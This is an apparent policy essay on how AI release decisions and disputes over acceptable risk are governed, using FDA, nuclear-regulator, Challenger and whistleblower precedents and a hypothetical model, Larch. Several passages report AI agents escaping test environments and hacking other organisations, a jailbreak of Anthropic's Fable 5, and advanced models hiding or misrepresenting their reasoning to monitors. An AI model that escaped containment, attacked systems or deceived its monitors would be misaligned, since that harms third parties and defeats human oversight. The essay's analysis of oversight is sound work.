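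*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) examined all 409 meetings of human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions agreed with 88% of the votes, which covered new drugs, new uses for existing drugs, and safety measures. Daval told AJMC (2024), a health care journal, that agreement on approvals was 86%. After a negative vote on a new drug, however, the FDA declined to approve it only 67% of the time. To reach 86% overall, the FDA must have overruled negative votes at a considerably higher rate than positive ones.

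Some agreement would occur even if the FDA ignored the committees. If committees favoured 75% of drugs and the FDA approved 80% without looking at the votes, the two would agree 65% of the time. The actual rate is well above that, but the FDA and its committees study the same trials, so the FDA may often reach the same conclusion independently. The study therefore can't show how many decisions the votes changed. An approval after a negative vote also doesn't always mean that the FDA rejected the advice, because a company can return with new data.

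The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Its review division usually decides whether to consult a committee, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. *No more FDA adcomm votes?* (Brennan, 2023) reports that the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. So although the FDA agrees with its advisers 88% of the time, it may still rely on them very little.

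### The aducanumab decision

The FDA's best-known disagreement with a committee concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in 2019, when an early analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial suggested that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly, but the other still showed no benefit.

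In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee of 11 whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* describes this as ten votes against approval, but the committee voted on the strength of the evidence and was not asked to vote on approval.

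The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. The drug clears plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had not asked the committee whether clearing plaques was enough. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who told The New York Times that this might be the worst FDA approval he could remember.

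FDA leaders could reasonably argue that patients with a fatal disease and few treatments should be free to accept weaker evidence. Critics pointed to the drug's high price and the brain swelling it often caused. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only within clinical trials. Biogen abandoned it in 2024 without completing the further trial the FDA had required.

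The decision is troubling mainly because the FDA changed its measure of success, which meant it could accept everything the committee had concluded about the trials and still approve the drug. An AI company could do the same by deciding, after seeing bad results, that some other score mattered more. Outsiders could detect the FDA's change only because the committee had met in public and the agency published its reasons.

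### What the drug system offers AI

AI companies and governments could copy that openness without waiting for better tests. If they published each recommendation beside the decision that followed, researchers could calculate how often decision makers overrule their advisers, as Daval and colleagues did. There would also need to be a rule for when a company or agency must ask for advice, because otherwise it could avoid asking when it expected an inconvenient recommendation.

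Other parts of drug regulation are harder to apply to AI. Before a large trial, a drug company and the FDA usually agree on what the trial will measure and what result would count as success. AI developers and governments have not agreed on a measure that connects a model's test scores to the harm it will cause. A drug trial can also compare benefits and side effects in the same patients. Most of Larch's benefits would go to its customers, but it could harm people who have never used it, and nobody can run a trial that randomly exposes half the country's hospitals to criminals using Larch.

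A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive, whereas an AI developer can release a model on inconclusive evidence unless someone stops it. The FDA also has authority over drug testing. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply and then wait 30 days, during which the agency can order it not to start. AI companies do not need similar permission for internal deployment.

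An approval agency would probably lean towards caution, for the same reason a company's safety advisers may. That bias may be reasonable if the danger is an epidemic, but it is harder to defend for a model whose main risk is occasional bad advice.

### Who can stop an AI release today

No public law in the EU or the United States requires a company to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Several governments there have other powers over a release.

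| Source of authority | Who assesses the risk | Who decides on release | Are reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company, and the Commission if it chooses to investigate | The company, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | The company may have to publish summaries, and the Commission must give the company reasons for an order |
| US voluntary framework | The National Security Agency, for hacking ability | The company, on paper | No |
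| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Not disclosed | The Commerce Department | No |
| California's frontier AI law | The company | The company | The company publishes a summary of its assessment |
| New York's frontier AI law, from 2027 | The company | The company | The company publishes a summary of its assessment |

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

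A company that follows the Code of Practice applies acceptance criteria it wrote itself and sends its safety report to the AI Office. It can then launch without the European Commission's approval, and if the Commission disagrees, it has to act after the launch. This is reasonable if the company can still switch the model off, but not if people have already downloaded it.

The first serious test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission could remove a finished product from Europe but could not act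 on an evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary system. It directs officials to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners.

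The order has the NSA director assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it sets no acceptable level of risk and gives no instructions for what should happen if the government thinks a covered model is too dangerous. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. Just Security points out that the administration could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

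The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the system could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that helped people make biological weapons would not qualify on that basis.

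The administration reportedly finished the framework by August 1 but has not published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

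On October 30, the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

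The government has the usual good reasons to keep its test questions secret, but those reasons do not apply to the procedure. Telling the public who makes the decision, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal would not help anyone break into a network.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

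Commerce gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, so the added risk was small. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had spent a total of thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

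Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. But even on Anthropic's account, the two sides may have agreed on the test results, since evaluators can fail to find a universal jailbreak while someone else finds a narrow one. Anthropic thought the remaining risk was acceptable because it was comparable to the risk from models already in use. The government may have estimated a higher risk, or it may have set a stricter limit on acceptable risk. It published neither an estimate nor a limit, so outsiders could not tell which, and Anthropic could not know what evidence would change the decision.

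Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it did not follow a formal testing process or any agreed threshold. It also noted the government's existing conflict with Anthropic, which made it hard to know whether safety was the motive. Executives have a financial interest in releasing a model, but officials can have improper motives too, and published reasons are one of the few ways to detect them.

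The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "novel and uncertain". The essay explains that Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a company's exports by sending it a letter. In this letter, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it restricted all foreign nationals. It also had to treat answering a foreigner's prompt as an export of the model, although the user receives only the answer, not the model's files, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce might reply that rivals can use large numbers of answers to train a copy.

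Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. The pressure may therefore have made the models safer. Without published estimates of the risk before and after, outsiders can't tell how much safer, or whether the improvement was worth almost three weeks without the models.

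### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events add up to a licensing system. In his view, no single step creates a licence, but the administration now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets early access, and when the public can use it. He adds that the administration has shown what can happen to a company that displeases it. He develops his questions about the secret framework in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the online journal Lawfare.

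His best evidence is that OpenAI behaved as if it needed the government's permission. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and had limited it at the government's request. OpenAI then waited twelve days for the government, until Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad release.

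It is still not a legal licence. OpenAI could have refused the request, and the government would then have needed a legal power to stop the launch. The only one it had used rested on the doubtful reading of export law. OpenAI may also have agreed partly because it shared the concern or wanted a good relationship with a large customer. Conner's argument is therefore strongest as a description of the pressure on companies, and it doesn't establish that every new model needs approval.

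In some ways the informal system is worse for companies than licensing would be. Under a licensing law, they would normally know what evidence to submit, when to expect an answer, and where to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the current process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. He also said the government had not hired the experts it needed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, made much the same criticism in Fortune of what he called a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

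Some of these critics support a government role. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided the process is set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian-led body to oversee the most advanced models, whereas the executive order gives the central role to the NSA.

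Under a law of this kind, an agency could refuse Larch's unrestricted release and explain that the evaluators estimated a 12% chance of major ransomware losses, that the legal limit was 3%, and that the developer could reapply with stronger safeguards. The developer could then dispute the estimate or meet the limit. Anthropic could do neither in June because it had only a letter that gave no specifics.

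### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment and describing how much outside evaluators were involved.

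California's law does not require the state's approval for deployment. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a company breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the state doesn't set the level of acceptable risk, so a company with a lenient framework can comply by following it.

New York came closer to regulating the decision itself. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The company would still have made the first judgment, but the attorney general could have asked a court to find that judgment unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments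 removed the ban. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. It requires companies to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and creates a state office to oversee them.

California's law also covers internal deployment, which most of the other powers do not. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. An official alarmed by a summary can ask the company about it, but the law gives the office no power to make the company stop using the model.

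## How disagreements over acceptable risk are handled

An official alarmed by a company's risk summary, the testers who wrote it and the chief executive who approved the release may each want a different response, and they can argue for months without finding out what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses public arguments about AI risk by sorting each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. For a release decision, sorting disputes by what could settle them is more practical.

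| What people disagree about | What they might say about Larch | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "The chance of an attack is 0.05%." "No, it's 0.5%." | A test of the stage where their estimates differ |
| Size of the harm or benefit | "The security firms need this." "Not as much as patients need hospitals." | Evidence about both, then a choice by someone with the authority to make it |
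| Who may impose the risk | "The total benefit is larger." "The patients never agreed to this." | Consent, or a decision by people who represent the patients |
| How much evidence is enough | "Our best estimate is under the limit." "The whole range should be." | A rule chosen before the results arrive |

When a head of safety and a chief executive disagree about a release, each can assume the other's estimate of the probability of harm is correct and see whether their own decision changes. If the head of safety would approve the release at the chief executive's figure, they disagree about the probability. If the head of safety would still refuse, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and another study of the probability probably won't help.

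Everyone should also write down a risk estimate before discussing the launch date, so that whether they want the release has less influence on their estimate.

### Same limit, different estimates

Suppose Larch's chief executive and head of safety both accept a 0.1% limit on the chance that the vetted release leads to a nationwide attack on hospitals. The chief executive estimates the chance at 0.05% and the head of safety at 0.5%. They compare their reasoning stage by stage.

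| Stage | Chief executive | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal a vetted firm's account within a year | 5% | 5% |
| They evade Larch's monitors for long enough to prepare an attack | 2% | 20% |
| The attack reaches hospitals nationwide | 50% | 50% |
| **All three** | **0.05%** | **0.5%** |

The tenfold difference comes entirely from different estimates of how often thieves would evade the monitors. The release would be exactly at the 0.1% limit if that rate were 4%, so the two executives need to know whether the true rate is above or below 4%.

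They decide to stage 1,000 account thefts with automated attackers. They agree beforehand to approve the release if there are 29 or fewer evasions and to stop it if there are 52 or more. Either result would show, with about 95% confidence, which side of 4% the true evasion rate is on. If the chief executive is right about the monitors, the release has about a 98% chance of being approved. If the head of safety is right, it will almost certainly be stopped. They also need a rule for results from 30 to 51, which would not settle the question.

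This works only if both of them trust the test. If the head of safety thinks real criminals are much cleverer than the automated attackers, the two of them will have to settle that question first, perhaps by hiring human attackers for some of the trials.

No such test could have resolved their earlier dispute, because both accepted a 0.05% estimate but the chief executive's limit was 0.1% and the head of safety's was 0.01%. They could still have agreed by changing the release. If better monitoring cut the risk below 0.01%, both would approve without either changing their mind about how bad an attack on hospitals would be. If the company can't reduce the risk that far, someone has to choose between the limits.

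A patient could object to a release even if both executives approve it, because the security firms get most of the benefit while the patient bears some of the risk and had no say. A lower probability of harm makes this objection less serious, but neither that nor the executives' agreement resolves it.

### The forecasters who barely moved

People can still disagree about a probability after trying hard to resolve their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one such attempt. In April and May 2023, researchers recruited 22 people with opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

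The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, whom the researchers found through staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

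They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible.

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

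Despite these differences, the two groups made some similar long-term forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

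The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

The study was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed with each other. Its subject was also much harder to test than a prediction about ransomware next year. Two people arguing about Larch's monitors can expect to do better than the participants did. They may do no better when the question is whether a far more capable model would turn against its developers, because they will bring the same starting points to the evidence as the participants did.

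It is better to report both estimates and the reasons for each than to report only an average, because an evaluator who chose the averaging method could in effect be making the release decision. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which forecasters often use for quantities that differ by large factors, is about 1.5%. With a 3% limit, the company would refuse the release under the first method and approve it under the second.

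### Delay, escalation and veto

The company needs a rule for what happens to a model while people disagree about whether its risk is acceptable. Delaying deployment for more tests makes sense when the dispute is about how likely harm is, as long as everyone knows which test they are waiting for and which result would end the delay. Otherwise testers can always ask for one more study, and executives can call off the delay when it becomes expensive.

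Escalating to the board is more useful when the dispute is about the limit on acceptable risk, because more testing won't settle it and directors have broader responsibilities than a product team. Transluce negotiated direct access to the board committee at OpenAI, and a company could give its own testers the same access so that directors hear more than management's side.

A veto protects a dissenter who can't persuade anyone else, but as more people hold one, more acceptable models get blocked. Suppose three reviewers each object to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they judge independently and any of them can block a release, they will stop 99% of the dangerous models and 27% of the acceptable ones. Real reviewers would read the same reports and share some blind spots, so both figures would be lower. A company could let each veto lapse after 30 days unless the board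 renewed it, so that a lone reviewer could force the board to look at a model but couldn't block it indefinitely.

### Recorded dissent at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has detailed procedures for employees who think the agency is wrong. They can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft, or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. The second process is more elaborate, and the NRC's 2023 rules describe it.

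An employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with an agency position normally talks to managers first. If that fails, the employee files a form that explains the objection, its importance for safety, and what could happen if the NRC doesn't change its position. The NRC then appoints a panel, usually of three people, one of whom normally comes from a list the employee supplies. The chair cannot be the employee's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and the NRC tries to keep anyone who helped form the disputed position off the panel.

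The panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it, which makes it harder for the panel to replace the employee's objection with a weaker one. It sends its conclusions to a senior manager, usually the head of the office that took the disputed position. That manager can reject the panel's advice but must give the employee written reasons. The employee can appeal, in most cases to the agency's top manager. An employee who loses still has to help carry out the decision.

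So the dissenter has no veto but does get an answer and a written record. The employee can ask the NRC to consider publishing the file, and because the NRC keeps these records, politicians can make specific requests for them too. In a September 2026 letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, two members of Congress asked the NRC for every dissent staff had filed during a sweeping rewrite of its regulations, with management's responses.

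Under the 2023 rules, the NRC aimed to finish reviewing a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, or about six months, with up to 77 more for an appeal. That is too slow for many decisions. Dave Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in *NRC's Decision Making* (2017). After one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded, the NRC let the owner keep the reactor running for up to 62 days without it. Some NRC staff filed differing professional opinions. A six-month review would have ended long after the 62 days, and a similar review of Larch would probably end long after its launch.

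The NRC has since tried to speed up the process and now aims to resolve differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a dispute will work on nothing else, and the agency will use a new screening tool to direct more resources to the issues that matter most for safety. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that many past disputes were "not all that safety significant".

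The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) two trials of a faster system for reviewing employee objections averaged 7.5 business days, which an AI company could fit into a release schedule. But both trials used the simpler non-concurrence process. The NRC also has to judge how important an objection is before deciding how much effort to spend on it, and its importance may be what the employee and the agency disagree about.

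### Fear of using the process

King told Nuclear News that staff use the two processes about ten times a year or fewer, although the NRC makes thousands of decisions. This could mean that staff usually settle disagreements by talking, or that they are afraid to object.

There is some evidence that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fear dissenting. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covers a survey of employees who had filed formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before making a decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the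 workforce was willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion.

People who felt mistreated may have been more likely to answer the 2014 survey, and a poor review can have other causes. But the NRC's inspector general confirmed several complaints about reviews. The former manager of the dissent programmes later wrote a 100-page study of reprisals, which Lochbaum discusses in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The NRC bans reprisals and revised its rules in 2023 partly in response to that study.

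An AI company that copied the forms and panels could therefore still hear very little from its testers. It could check for this by asking them in an anonymous survey whether they would use the process, and by comparing the later pay and promotions of people who had used it and people who hadn't.

### The launch of Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stop rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. The company first recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

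NASA managers objected to the Thiokol engineers' recommendation not to launch Challenger. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, had sided with the engineers but reversed himself under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's own management, according to the Online Ethics Center. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the rockets would fail, and they couldn't, because they had no launches below 53°F to learn from. With the burden of proof reversed, the missing data became a reason to launch instead of a reason to wait, and managers could reach the opposite decision without new evidence about the seals.

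The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had originally recommended against launching, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers changed position. They also didn't understand that Rockwell, another contractor, thought ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch. The commission considered it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

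The commission also found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the evening's teleconference. By its account, NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise a long-standing problem with the joints, then failed to fix it, and finally came to treat it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster, but by the rule of three, that record showed only that the chance of losing a shuttle was below about 12% per flight.

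An AI company can guard against the failure of communication fairly easily. If managers replace the testers' recommendation with their own, the chief executive should receive both, along with the names of those who still object. The company should also set a rule for the burden of proof in advance, such as what Larch's executives will do if the test produces 30 to 51 evasions.

### Resignation, disclosure and whistleblower law

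Employees who fail to change a decision from inside a company can resign. A respected researcher's resignation can alert outsiders, as when Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. But the company then loses someone who was willing to object. Leaving can also cost employees money. Vox reported that month that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

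Going public while still employed puts more pressure on a company, but it may reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and the employee can be fired. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. AI developers can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The same protection covers reports that a developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee each month on what they are doing in response.

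The act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. A tester who learns that Larch's company hid a failed test from the state has a strong claim to protection. But a tester who accepts the company's 0.05% estimate and thinks the limit should be 0.01% may have trouble, because the company has hidden nothing and followed its own framework. A court would have to decide whether a 0.05% chance counts as a substantial danger.

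Other laws fill some of the gaps. US securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which could include lying to shareholders about safety. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. But the employees who test the most advanced American models mostly work outside the EU.

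### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on October 2, and OpenAI publicly defended them on October 9.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not specify in its statement what the researchers had done.

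Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

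Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To tell what happened, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who made similar mistakes. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, since leaked details of a model or its security could help attackers.

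Resolving the dispute required a ruling on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, preferably before anyone was fired. OpenAI could have asked its board committee or an independent investigator for one. A veto or a delay would not have helped, because the dispute wasn't over whether to release a particular model. The publicly known steps were an internal investigation, dismissal, and then an open letter from the researchers to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. California's law would not clearly have protected conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

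Whatever OpenAI's reasons for firing the three safety researchers, other employees now have to guess how much they can safely say. The three researchers fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. The embedded assessments OpenAI announced the following month depend on staff being willing to talk. Publishing the rule on what staff can say, with examples of permitted conversations, would reduce the guessing without revealing anything about the three researchers.

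### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported a much wider disagreement in Madison Mills's article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. They said some employees had found the models difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

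An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited a delay in training a recent model.

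Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the debate is serious, but not what share of the staff is worried. People with strong fears may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Employees who share those fears disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to keep the most capable models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

Anthropic's reply is a good argument against relying on internal use as the safe option, since the Hugging Face attack came from inside OpenAI. But the reply doesn't address the view of employees who want to stop training. Neither company gave a probability of harm or a limit that would let outsiders compare its position with its staff's.

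More testing may not settle this dispute either. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An employee who believes this will trust a clean test result less than an executive who doesn't. Before running more tests, the two would have to agree on what evidence could show that a model wasn't deceiving them, and on whether to hold the model back if no evidence could.

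Besides going to the press, the employees could raise concerns internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets staff raise concerns about how the company follows it, and Anthropic's May 2025 policy provided for anonymous reports of violations. These procedures suit employees who think the company has broken its rules, but many of these employees may think the rules themselves allow too much risk. Either company could find out by surveying its staff anonymously about each unreleased model. Staff would estimate how likely serious harm would be if the model were released, kept for internal use or shut down, and say how much risk they would accept. The board would then know how many people were worried, and whether they disagreed with management about how dangerous the model was or about how much risk was acceptable.
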